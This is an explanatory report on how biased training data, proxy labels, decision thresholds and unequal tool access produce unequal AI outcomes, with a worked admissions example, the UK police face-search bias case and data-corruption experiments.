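# How Biased Training Data and Unequal Access to AI Tools Affect What People Get from AI Systems

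## How a group difference reaches an AI system's output

Algorithmic bias is the usual name for an AI system's tendency to make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others, or to give some groups worse results. Researchers have documented it in hiring, credit scoring, health care and face recognition. Most of these systems learn from examples. A training program takes in many past cases, finds regularities that link the details of each case to its outcome, and stores them in a model, which then makes predictions about new people. Such a model can give men and women, or Black and white people, different results even if nobody writes a rule about sex or race.

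Suresh and Guttag (2019) argued in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that the common explanation "biased data" covers too many separate problems to help anyone fix them. They illustrated this with two imaginary engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's because it has too few examples of women. She collects more photographs of women, and the detector improves. The other trains a model to predict how suitable job candidates are, using human assessors' ratings of earlier candidates, and the model scores women lower. He also collects more records of women, but nothing changes, because the model already had plenty of examples and the new records carry the same kind of faulty rating that it had learned to reproduce.

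### From a population to a decision

Suppose a college runs a free evening course with more applicants than places, and it wants to give the places to people who will finish.

A group difference can start in applicants' lives, before anyone collects data. If one district has had worse schools and longer working hours, its people may finish less often. The district then has a lower base rate (the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true), and a model trained on accurate records will predict that lower rate. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias, and perfect measurement does not remove it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a case at Amazon between 2014 and 2017. The company trained a tool to rate résumés for technical jobs, using ten years of its own hiring records. The records were accurate, but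 most of the people hired were men. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "captain of a women's chess club", and those that named either of two women's colleges. Amazon removed the gendered terms, but the model picked up other signs of gender, and the company gave up the project.

Next, somebody has to collect records about people, and the records may leave some of them out. Coverage is how well the training data represent the people or languages a system will meet. The *Introduction* to the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives the example of Boston's Street Bump app, which used the sensors in residents' phones to find potholes. The app collected more data from the richer parts of the city, where more people owned smartphones. Coverage can also be thin in a fair sample. A group that makes up 5%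 of the population makes up about 5% of the records, so a model has less data to use when it makes predictions about that group. Having less data does harm only if the group differs from the majority in a way that affects the prediction. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) concluded from experiments that thin coverage causes less discrimination than researchers commonly assume.

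Each record also needs a label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict. The college can use its register, which shows who finished. Most organisations care about something harder to observe, so they use a proxy, a measurable substitute. Arrests stand in for crime, grades for academic success, and a diagnosis for an illness. A proxy is often wrong in one direction for one group, and more data does not average out that error as it would a random one. Suresh and Guttag give the example of factory workers who have more recorded mistakes because supervisors watch them more closely, even if they make no more mistakes than others. Women more often go undiagnosed for conditions whose symptoms include pain, so counting diagnoses understates how many women are ill. A bad label can produce the same low figure for a group as historical bias, but with historical bias the figure is accurate.

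The label deserves more suspicion than any other column in a dataset. An error in an ordinary input may not affect the predictions, but Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that an error in the label is certain to pull the predictions away from what the organisation meant to predict.

Training then fits a single set of patterns to everyone, even though the same detail can mean opposite things in two groups. Google and Facebook once tried to block users with uncommon names as probable fakes. In a culture where most people have rare names, a common name is the better sign of a fake, but a model that has learned from the majority culture treats a rare name as the sign. More data may not fix this. Levels of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes, differ in complex ways between ethnic groups and between the sexes, so a single model of diabetes complications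 may suit no group well, even if the data includes equal numbers from each.

The trained model gives each applicant a score, which in the college's case is an estimated chance of finishing. The score has no effect until the deployer chooses a threshold above which it will act. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system on other people, and it may not be the vendor that built it. Its choice of threshold depends on which kind of mistake it considers worse. The deployer's aim can by itself create a gap between groups. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a 2016 investigation of Amazon's free same-day delivery, which found that in many US cities the service covered more than twice as large a share of white residents as of Black residents. Amazon said that it based its decisions on cost and efficiency and that race was not a factor, which can be true even though the gap existed. Outsiders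 do not know how the system worked or how much, if at all, it used machine learning.

People may also use a score for a purpose its designers never tested. Suresh and Guttag cite tools that estimate a person's chance of committing a future crime, which courts have used to help set the length of a sentence. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harm from AI projects, describes a more common change, in which a model that assists a person comes to decide alone.

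Finally, the decision produces new records. The college learns how its admitted students do, but never learns whether the people it refused would have finished. If it trains next year's model on this year's students, its own mistakes will have shaped the data. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions produce the data it is later trained on. A prediction can also make itself come true, as when a low published estimate of a house's price puts buyers off and the house sells for less.

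Even if the college's model were faultless, results would still differ when applicants have unequal access to AI tools. Applicants may use these tools to write their applications, for instance, and two equally able people will submit different text if only one can afford a good tool. Darapaneni and colleagues cite figures from the mobile industry body GSMA showing that women's use of mobile internet in India is about a third lower than men's. A gap like this leaves women underrepresented in phone data and also limits what they can submit to a system that someone else runs.

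Group differences reach the output of chatbots and image generators in much the same way, though less of the process is visible. The training records are text and pictures, mostly from the web. In the first stage of a chatbot's training, the label is the next word in the text, and there may be no explicit score or threshold for an outsider to inspect.

### Why deleting the group does not help

Stanford's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* defines a protected attribute as one that the law forbids using to discriminate in a decision. In the United States, these include race, religion, sex, age and disability. Deleting the protected attribute from the data before training, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, fails because of proxies, here meaning features that reveal group membership indirectly. A first name can be enough to reveal it, though more often it is revealed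 by many weak hints combined.

Many features that each differ only slightly between two groups can together predict a person's group well. If the groups are equal in size and their averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of n independent, normally distributed features, the best possible guess at a person's group is right with probability Φ(0.2√n / 2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x. That probability is 54% with one feature, 69% with 25 and 84% with 100. A browsing history holds far more than a hundred features. Barocas and co-authors explain in the textbook's chapter *Classification* that if the deleted attribute helped to predict the label, training will recover it from the remaining features and produce essentially the same model. Ceccon and colleagues measure the strength of these proxies by training a second model to predict the protected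 attribute from all the other features and seeing how well it does.

Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, ran this kind of check on German résumés written by language models. They took 30 real, anonymous profiles from a job-matching service, combined each with 40 names, half of them male and half female, and had every model write all 1,200 résumés. They then deleted the names and contact details and converted gendered job titles, such as *Beraterin* for a female consultant, to a common form. A simple classifier that used only word frequencies could still tell whether a résumé had started from a man's or a woman's name, with 82.5% accuracy for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 87.7% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where guessing would give 50%. The most informative word was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral term for a specialist, which the models used more often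 for women. The classifier could barely tell whether the name had been German or Turkish, with accuracy between 50% and 52% for the same two models. Leininger and colleagues note that a later screening system could use the recoverable gender to discriminate, but that their experiment does not show that any system does.

Deleting the proxies as well removes some relevant information. Years of programming experience help an employer judge a programmer, but they also correlate with sex, since boys and girls tend to start at different ages. And deleting inputs doesn't change the label, so if assessors underrated women, the model still learns to reproduce their ratings.

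### One model, two groups, one threshold

The numbers in this example are invented. For a trial year, the college admits everyone, 1,000 applicants from North district and 1,000 from South, and afterwards compares each person's score with that person's outcome. The model does not use applicants' districts.

| Score (estimated chance of finishing) | North: applicants | North: finished | South: applicants | South: finished |
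|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 400 | 80 |
| 40% | 300 | 120 | 300 | 120 |
| 60% | 300 | 180 | 200 | 120 |
| 80% | 200 | 160 | 100 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 400 |

In both districts, a score equals the percentage of people with that score who finish. For example, 60% of the people who score 60% finish. Overall, 50% of people finish in North and 40% in South.

Suppose the college had set a threshold of 50%. It would have given places to 500 people from North and 300 from South. The selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, is then 50% for North and 30% for South. The false positive rate, the share of non-finishers who would have received a place, is 32% for North (160 of 500) and 17% for South (100 of 600). The false negative rate, the share of finishers who would have been turned away, is 32% for North (160 of 500) and 50% for South (200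 of 400). Precision, the share of selected people who finish, is nearly the same for both districts, at 68% for North and 67% for South.

| Threshold | District | Selection rate | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | North | 80% | 68% | 8% | 58% |
| 30% | South | 60% | 47% | 20% | 53% |
| 50% | North | 50% | 32% | 32% | 68% |
| 50% | South | 30% | 17% | 50% | 67% |
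| 70% | North | 20% | 8% | 68% | 80% |
| 70% | South | 10% | 3% | 80% | 80% |

So at the middle threshold a South applicant who would have finished has an even chance of refusal, while a North applicant who would have finished faces a risk of about one in three. The college could reply that its offers are equally well founded in both districts, and it would be right. (Much of the dispute over crime prediction has this shape.)

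Raising the threshold to 70% halves the difference in selection rates, from 20 percentage points to 10, but South's rate falls from three fifths of North's to one half. The gap therefore shrinks when measured as a difference and grows when measured as a ratio, which is the measure used in the four-fifths rule in US employment practice. Lowering the threshold to 30% narrows the gap in false negatives from 18 points to 12 but widens the gap in false positives from 15 to 21. None of the three thresholds closes every gap. Darapaneni and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated population of 20,000 with base rates of 50% and 30%. At every threshold applied to both groups, the group with the higher base rate had more false positives and fewer false negatives.

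Statistical bias means an estimate that misses the true value in a consistent direction. The college's scores are right on average in both districts, so they are statistically unbiased, but its results are plainly unequal. Whether those results are unlawful is a separate question. Emory and Grossman (2026) explain in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* that US courts recognise disparate treatment, which is intentional disadvantage to a protected group, and disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice has a discriminatory effect. District is not a protected attribute, but it may be a proxy for race. Emory and Grossman also hold that all discriminatory bias is statistical bias, which seems too strong, because accurate scores like the college's could still produce a disparate impact. Falelakis, Dimara and Anagnostopoulos (2026) note in *Systemic Data Bias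 in Real-World AI Systems* that the EU's AI Act does not prescribe any particular measure of fairness.

### Three ways to measure a gap

Error rates by group, as in the table above, show whom a system's mistakes affect. To calculate them, an auditor needs to know each person's group and true outcome. The auditor also has to report each group separately, because an overall average can hide a high error rate in a small group. In IJB-A, a set of photographs that developers used to test face analysis, only 4.4% of the images showed darker-skinned women. A system that failed on a third of those images would have lost about 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy.

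Error rates are much weaker evidence about cause. Suppose the college's office loses the certificates of one in four finishers from South, whatever their score, so the register lists only 300 of the district's 400 finishers. A new model, trained on that register with postcodes among its features, gives a score of 60% to South applicants whose real chance of finishing is 80%, and 45% to those whose real chance is 60%. With the threshold at 50%, South's selection rate drops from 30% to 10%, and the college turns away 320 of the 400 South applicants who would finish. An auditor who checks the new scores against the same register will find them accurate, since 60% of the South applicants with a score of 60% appear there as finishers. The auditor will also see a large gap in error rates and a base rate of 30% that seems to account for it. Someone would have to examine how the office handles certificates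 to discover that some were lost.

A paired test gives stronger evidence of cause. It changes one thing about a case, such as a name, keeps everything else fixed, and compares the system's answers. A difference that recurs over many pairs must therefore come from the change. The German résumé experiment had this design. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) applied it to hiring by language models, using job-equivalent résumés that carried no names and differed only in cues such as languages and hobbies. Without bias, each résumé in a pair should win half the time, but they found win rates that differed from this. Some cues, such as a robotics club, may hint at skill as well as a person's background. Tan and colleagues argue that skill is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the ranking of the groups stayed similar in male-dominated, female-dominated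 and neutral occupations. They also warn against reading their results as a rate of discrimination in real hiring, where applicants do not come in matched pairs. A paired test also misses any gap that arises through the details it holds fixed. The college's original model would pass a test that changed only the district on each file, because that changes no score, but the 20-point gap in selection would remain.

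The third method compares a system's output with its training data. If women are 70% of the cooks in the training pictures but 85% of the cooks in the output, the model has increased the imbalance, an effect known as bias amplification. Companies seldom publish their training data, so researchers often compare the output with statistics about the world instead. For example, Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so a program translating a Turkish sentence into English has to pick one. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, whose study is described in the textbook's *Introduction*, found that they could predict the choice almost perfectly by combining labour statistics on the share of women in the occupation mentioned in the sentence with the general habit in written English of using "he" when the sex is unknown.

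If the gap between groups is larger in a system's output than in the data, this suggests that the cause is training or the way the system generates answers, but the comparison doesn't show which. If the gaps are equal, the next place to look is the records and their labels. The comparison also can't establish what the output should be. By 2018, when women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies, Google had deliberately changed its image search for "CEO" to show a higher share of women than before. Measured against the 5%, that change would count as an error.

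## Police face search in the United Kingdom

Police in the United Kingdom can compare a picture of an unknown person, such as one from a shop's camera or a witness's phone, with about 19 million photographs of people they have detained. These custody photographs are in the Police National Database, which the country's forces share. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test, forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month with software from the German company Cognitec. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, buys the software. Police call this retrospective facial recognition. Live facial recognition instead uses cameras to compare people in a street with a watchlist as they walk past.

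Face search appeals to police mainly because it is fast. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifying someone took about fourteen days without a face search and typically minutes with one. But the software picks out the wrong person more often for some groups than for others. The UK case is unusually well documented because a government laboratory measured this gap and journalists obtained police papers describing an attempt to reduce it.

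### From a photograph to a list of candidates

A search starts with a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image. The software finds the face, locates the eyes, and uses a neural network to turn the face into a list of numbers. The vendor trained this network on photographs of many people, each labelled with the person's identity, and adjusted it until pictures of the same person gave similar numbers and pictures of different people gave dissimilar ones.

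The software also holds a list of numbers for every custody photograph. It compares the probe's list with each of these, scores each pair for similarity, and returns the highest-scoring photographs as a ranked list of candidates.

This procedure does not establish whether the wanted person is in the database. Without a threshold, the software always returns the most similar faces it has, even if they all belong to strangers. A threshold removes any candidate who scores below it, so a search can return no candidates. A low threshold leaves strangers who resemble the wanted person on the list, while a high one may remove the right person, especially when the probe is blurred or the custody photograph is old, since poor pictures tend to lower the scores of true matches.

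The false positive rate here is the share of searches for someone not in the database that still return at least one candidate. The true match rate is the share of searches for someone in the database that return that person.

### What earlier tests found

The best-known evidence that face software works better for some groups than others comes from a different task, guessing whether a face is a man's or a woman's. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs were wrong about darker-skinned women between 21% and 35% of the time, and about lighter-skinned men less than 1% of the time. Buolamwini and Gebru also counted who appeared in the pictures that developers were using, including the IJB-A set, where they found few darker-skinned women.

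A program can misjudge a person's sex and still recognise the person, so the study did not show how well police searches worked. In 2019, Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST, the US standards institute, reported how well 189 algorithms recognised people in about 18 million photographs. Missed matches varied somewhat between groups, but false positives varied much more, often by a factor of ten and sometimes by more than a hundred. In photographs from immigration records, false positive rates were highest for people from Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans, and women generally had higher rates than men. Some of the most accurate programs for searching a large database showed hardly any difference in false positives between groups.

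*Facial recognition technology* (2026), published by the face-comparison vendor CaraComp, cites a more recent figure from the Federation of American Scientists. In the best system as of March 2025, false positives were 358 times as common among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men between 35 and 50. That ratio is bound to be large because it compares two extreme groups. Without the rate for each group, a reader cannot tell whether false matches are common or very rare in either.

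### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the rates for the version of Cognitec's software that searches the police database. The Home Office commissioned the work from the laboratory, which is the UK's measurement institute. The test used photographs of 401 volunteers, who came from agencies for actors and extras and from a group of police cadets under 18. The software searched about 180,000 custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, with about 30,000 of women and 30,000 of men for each of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and White).

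In 3,513 searches, the volunteer in the probe image also had a photograph in this reference set. In another 3,914, the scientists removed the volunteer's photograph, so any candidate the software returned was the wrong person. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so with photographs of this quality it almost never missed someone who was in the set, whatever their group.

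The differences appeared once the scientists applied a threshold. At 0.9, the software produced no false positives but found the right person in only 91.9% of searches. The true match rate was 98% for Asian, 91% for White and 87% for Black volunteers, and these differences were statistically significant. At 0.8, the overall true match rate rose to 99.0%, and the false positive rate was 0.04% for White, 4.0% for Asian and 5.5% for Black volunteers.

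| Group | True match rate at 0.9 | False positive rate at 0.85 | False positive rate at 0.8 | False positive rate at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 92.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 90.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| Asian women | 96.9% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
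| All volunteers | 91.9% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 32.6% |

Newspapers reported that the system produced false positives almost 100 times as often for Black women as for White women. That ratio comes from the 0.8 threshold, where the rates are 9.9% and 0.1%. At 0.7 the ratio is only about five, but a search for a Black woman who is not in the reference set returns someone else 72% of the time. A stricter threshold reduces the difference between the two groups' rates but increases their ratio, as with the college's places.

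The ratio of 100 is also very uncertain. The standard error on the White women's rate is as large as the rate itself, because a single volunteer accounts for all the false matches. One more such volunteer would have roughly halved the ratio. The Black women's rate comes from 60 people and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 15%. Still, the gap between White volunteers and the other two groups is far too big to be due to chance.

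Two features of the test probably make the software look better than it is in police use. The photographs were sharp, and the photographers retook any blurred ones. The reference set was also about a hundred times smaller than the police database, and every extra photograph is another chance for a stranger to score above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, the software gave a false match in 0.2% of searches against 180,000 photographs. If each comparison with a stranger carries the same small risk, it would give one in about 19% of searches against 19 million. The 19% is only a rough guide, because real databases contain repeated pictures of the same people and a different mix of groups. But police could still see false positives at 0.9, even though there were none in the test.

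### Who bears the error

Any direct harm from a false positive falls on the stranger whose custody photograph comes up, not on the person in the probe image, whom the police are still looking for. Most candidates are of the same ethnic group and sex as the person in the probe image, so the high false positive rate in searches for Black women mainly puts other Black women on the candidate lists.

How many people from each group come first on the list also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory calculated how often people from each group would come first in searches for people who are not in the reference set, if the probes followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. The table below compares its results at a threshold of 0.7 with each group's share of those arrests.

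| Group | Share of arrests | Share of strangers ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |

Black women make up 1% of the people searched for in this simulation but 9% of the strangers the software returns. Asian men's share of the strangers is almost four times their share of the searches. Some of this difference comes from the balanced reference set, in which only a sixth of the photographs show White men. The real database presumably has many more White men, and so more strangers who resemble a White suspect. Even with no threshold, White men made up 47% of first-ranked strangers, compared with 69% of the searches.

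The laboratory instead concluded from these figures that the choice of probes can matter more than the software's bias. With equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women were 37% of the first-ranked strangers and White men 4%. When the searches followed the pattern of arrests, White men outnumbered Black women. The laboratory's point is fair for the total number of people affected, but it does little to reassure a Black woman in the database, because each search for someone of her group is still far more likely to return a stranger than a search for a White man.

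Some groups are more likely than others to be in the database. Black people were about 4% of the population of England and Wales in the 2021 census, but nearly 10% of the arrests that the laboratory used. An arrest can be enough to put someone's photograph in the database that the software searches. Wilding and Milmo report in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that the custody photographs include many people who were never charged with a crime. A later section discusses what arrest records measure.

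### Where the gap comes from

The reference set held equal numbers from each group, so its make-up cannot explain why the error rates differed. All the volunteers posed for the same cameras. The remaining explanations are the software and possibly the way the cameras captured different faces.

The most obvious possible cause is that the training data included too few Black women. A network trained on few Black women may not learn to tell them apart well, and may give two of them similar numbers. The laboratory's report does not describe the photographs Cognitec used to train its software, so its results cannot confirm this explanation. The strongest support comes from NIST's 2019 tests, in which many algorithms had high false positive rates for East Asian faces, but a number of those developed in China did not. Developers in China probably trained on more East Asian faces, though they may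 have differed from other developers in other ways. Experimenters can test the explanation directly by removing a group from the training data, as the next section describes.

The laboratory's rates rule out some simple explanations. If the cause were cameras recording too little detail in darker skin, Black men and Black women should have had about the same false positive rate, but at 0.8 the rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. The software also did not do worse for women in every group, since Asian men had a slightly higher rate than Asian women, though that difference could be due to chance.

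The rates also suggest that the software makes errors in two ways. Asian volunteers had more false positives than White volunteers, but the software also found them more often when they were in the database. This would happen if scores for Asian faces were somewhat high for both correct and incorrect matches, making the same threshold looser for them. A stricter threshold for Asian faces would remove most of the difference. At 0.85, the software found 99.2% of Asian volunteers with a false positive rate of 0.2%, which is close to its results for White volunteers at 0.8 (98.7% and 0.04%).

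No threshold works as well for Black volunteers. At 0.85, the software found 96.8% of them with a false positive rate of 0.6%, both worse than its results for White volunteers at 0.8. It is less accurate at telling Black people apart, and changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other.

Volunteers aged 42 and over had a false positive rate of 0.1% at 0.8, compared with 5.2% for those in their twenties. The laboratory reports results by age and by ethnicity, but not for the two combined. If the White volunteers were older on average, age could explain part of the gap between ethnic groups.

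### The threshold that went up and came down again

The police knew about the bias long before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, describes internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, through which police leaders coordinate. The chiefs learned in September 2024 that the laboratory had found more false matches in searches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The council ordered forces to use a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, according to its documents.

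The share of searches that returned a potential match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave "results of limited benefit", and the council reversed the change the following month.

The forces could point to a real loss. At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56% to 14% means 10,500 fewer searches each month that give police anyone to follow up. Some of the lost candidates would have been the right person, and some of the crimes were serious. One of the Home Office's examples of what face search can do is the arrest, within 48 hours, of a man who had followed a woman off a bus and attacked her.

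Nobody can tell from the two percentages how many of the lost candidates were correct. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced the true match rate by about seven percentage points. If the same held for police photographs, most of the lost leads would have been false matches. But crime scene pictures are often much worse than the laboratory's, and their true matches score lower, so a strict threshold may also have removed many good leads. Checking a sample of the lost candidates against the outcome of each investigation would have helped to estimate how many were correct. Wilding and Boffey mention no such check in their account of the documents.

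Pete Fussey, a professor who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the episode raises the question of whether the tool is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. "Convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights," he said, adding that wrong matches waste police time. His objection is strongest if most of the recovered leads were false, but the choice was harder if many were true, because losing those leads could also hurt the victims of unsolved crimes.

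The Home Office and the council would not tell the journalists which threshold is in use now, but one official figure narrows it down. The Home Office wrote that at the setting the police use, the software returned the true match in over 99% of searches where there was one to find. In the laboratory's results, the true match rate reaches 99% only at a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the gaps in false positives are large. The Home Office also said that at this setting the software is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

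Outsiders could not question the reversal when it happened. Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to a government answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page, and received the laboratory's final report in April 2025. The Home Office published it that December. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only the week before it issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), in which its deputy commissioner called the silence "disappointing". Home Office tests of the newly updated software in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men and uneven performance across racial groups, although the software made more correct matches than before.

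### From candidate to suspect

Officials defend the system by pointing to the people who check its results. A trained operator looks through the candidates and passes on any who seem to match. An investigating officer then reviews the picture and has to find other evidence before acting. The Home Office says no decision is based on the software alone. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. The number of people police had questioned after a false match is unknown.

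Human review catches mistakes, but it is a weaker check than it sounds. The software has picked the closest faces out of millions, so a stranger at the top of the list is likely to look much like the wanted person. An operator who compares the two pictures is nearly repeating what the software has just done. Evidence about where the candidate was at the time, or about height or clothing, is more useful because it does not depend on the face.

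An arrest in New York shows what can happen when officers do not give such evidence enough weight. In April 2025, police there arrested Trevis Williams after using face recognition to investigate a case of public lewdness in Manhattan. In The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, Williams gave his own height as 6 feet 2 inches and the wanted man's as 5 feet 6, a difference of about 20 centimetres. The *New York Times* reported in August 2025 that after the search a detective had shown the victim a set of photographs that included Williams's, and the victim had picked it out. The police then seemed to have two pieces of evidence, a software match and a witness. But the software had selected Williams because he resembled the man on camera, and that resemblance could just as easily mislead a witness. Williams is Black, but one arrest cannot show whether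 a difference in the software's accuracy between racial groups played any part. New York's police also use a different system.

British inspectors have since found officers taking the same kind of shortcut. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, published its findings in November 2026, after ministers asked it to examine these searches and whether the bias had affected anyone. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting, says some investigators did not know that a face match is intelligence to follow up, not evidence. Some acted on potential matches without making enough other enquiries, and in a few cases heavy reliance on a match led to "inappropriate investigative action". Users had also uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors found that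 the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

These findings weaken the claim that review makes up for the bias. They also make the absence of reported wrongful arrests weaker evidence that none occurred, because forces do not always log their searches. If police do not record that a face match first led them to someone, nobody can later count that person among the system's mistakes. According to CaraComp, the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. The share was 56% before the threshold went up in 2024, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same searches. It is not known how many of the matches were correct.

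Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities". The inspectors wanted clearer law because no comprehensive statute governs these searches. A week earlier, the government had promised new legislation and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

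The Home Office has also bought a replacement algorithm. In December 2025 it said that operational testing would begin early in 2026 and that it expected to bring the software into use that year. The inspectors' findings of November 2026 still describe a biased algorithm. The Home Office says that police can use the replacement "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". This was partly true of the old software too, since the National Physical Laboratory judged the differences in its false positives at a threshold of 0.85 too small to be statistically significant. The police gave up a stricter threshold in 2024 because it produced too few leads. The replacement will therefore need to find enough of the right people in poor photographs at the settings where its errors are spread evenly across demographic groups.

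## Experiments that plant bias in training data

With a public dataset and a small model, researchers can test how bias in training data affects a model's results. They damage part of the data by a known amount, train a model on the damaged copy, and test it on unaltered records. They may delete members of one group, which reduces the group's coverage, or change some of its labels from the favourable answer to the unfavourable one. Outsiders can't run this kind of experiment on Cognitec's face-search software, because only the company can retrain it with more photographs of Black women and see whether its false matches fall.

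An audit of a finished product can measure a gap, but it can't show whether missing records, faulty labels or harder cases caused it. In an experiment, researchers train two models identically except for the damage they plant in one model's data, so any difference between the models' gaps must come from that damage or from chance. Because training is partly random, they repeat it several times to see how much the results vary. They also know which labels they made wrong, whereas the auditor of the college's admissions model had only the same faulty register that the model had learned from.

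### Deleting people and flipping labels

Ceccon and colleagues compared the two kinds of damage on seven datasets that fairness researchers often use. They trained three kinds of simple model on five tables of facts about people or places, and neural networks on two collections of medical images. In each dataset, they either deleted 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group or flipped the same shares of that group's favourable labels. They trained the models ten times on each version of the data.

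Their main measure was the gap between groups in the true positive rate, which is the share of people who actually have the outcome whom the model correctly identifies. In Adult, a set of US census records, a model trained on the original data identified 61% of the men who earned more than $50,000 and 53% of the women who did, a gap of 8 percentage points. The table gives this gap for logistic regression, one of the simple models, and for the neural networks. The last column gives the strength of the proxies, where 0.5 means the other features give no information about a person's group and 1 means they identify it perfectly.

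| Dataset and prediction | Groups | Gap, original data | Gap, group deleted | Gap, 20% of labels flipped | Gap, all labels flipped | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: high income | Men, women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Adult: high income | Married, unmarried | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| Compas: no reoffending | White, Black | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Crime: low local violence | White, other | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
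| Folktables: employed | White, other | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
| German: good credit risk | Over 25, 25 or under | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| NIH: disease on chest X-ray | Men, women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k: skin tumour | Lighter skin, darker skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |

On average across the eight rows, deleting the whole group widened the gap by about 1 point. Flipping a fifth of the group's favourable labels widened it by 6 points, and flipping all of them widened it by 24. Deleting 80% of the group never widened or narrowed the gap by more than 3 points.

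Deletion probably had so little effect because the same patterns often hold in both groups. For example, education and working hours predict income for women much as they do for men. In the Adult data, the gap stayed at 9 points with only a fifth of the women left, and jumped to 21 only when all of them were removed. Deleting unmarried people even raised their true positive rate, from 29% to 37%. Only 7% of them had a high income, compared with 45% of married people, so a model trained on their records probably learns to give lower scores to anyone who seems to be unmarried.

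The models did not receive the protected attribute, and flipped labels did the most harm where proxies were strong enough to reveal it. A model can infer a patient's sex almost perfectly from a chest X-ray. If every diseased woman is labelled "healthy", the model can learn that women's X-rays never show disease, while its results for men hardly change. In the Folktables data the proxies were weak, so the model could not link the false labels to one group. It identified fewer employed people in both groups, and the gap between them stayed small despite the damage.

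The team tested this explanation by deleting features from the Adult data one at a time, starting with the strongest proxy for sex. *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, a shorter account of the work by Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, reports that as proxy strength fell from 0.93 to 0.56, the same flipped labels widened the gap less and less.

The comparison is set up in a way that makes labels somewhat more likely to appear responsible, because turning favourable labels into unfavourable ones directly changes what the gap measures. But deleting everyone in a group is the most extreme form of under-representation, and it still had little effect in most of these datasets. The team's most striking claim has weaker support. When a fifth of a group's favourable labels were wrong, leaving the group out of training gave a smaller gap than including it in six of the eight comparisons. The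 difference was clearly larger than the variation between runs only for marital status.

Ceccon and colleagues also propose the Data Bias Profile, a set of three numbers used to look for these problems in a dataset that nobody has deliberately damaged. The first is the difference between the groups' shares of the records, and the second is the proxy strength shown in the table. The third, meant to detect bad labels, compares how well a model ranks favourable cases above unfavourable ones for each group. When the team planted one kind of damage, the matching number usually rose and the other two stayed fairly flat, although the label measure barely changed on the Compas data.

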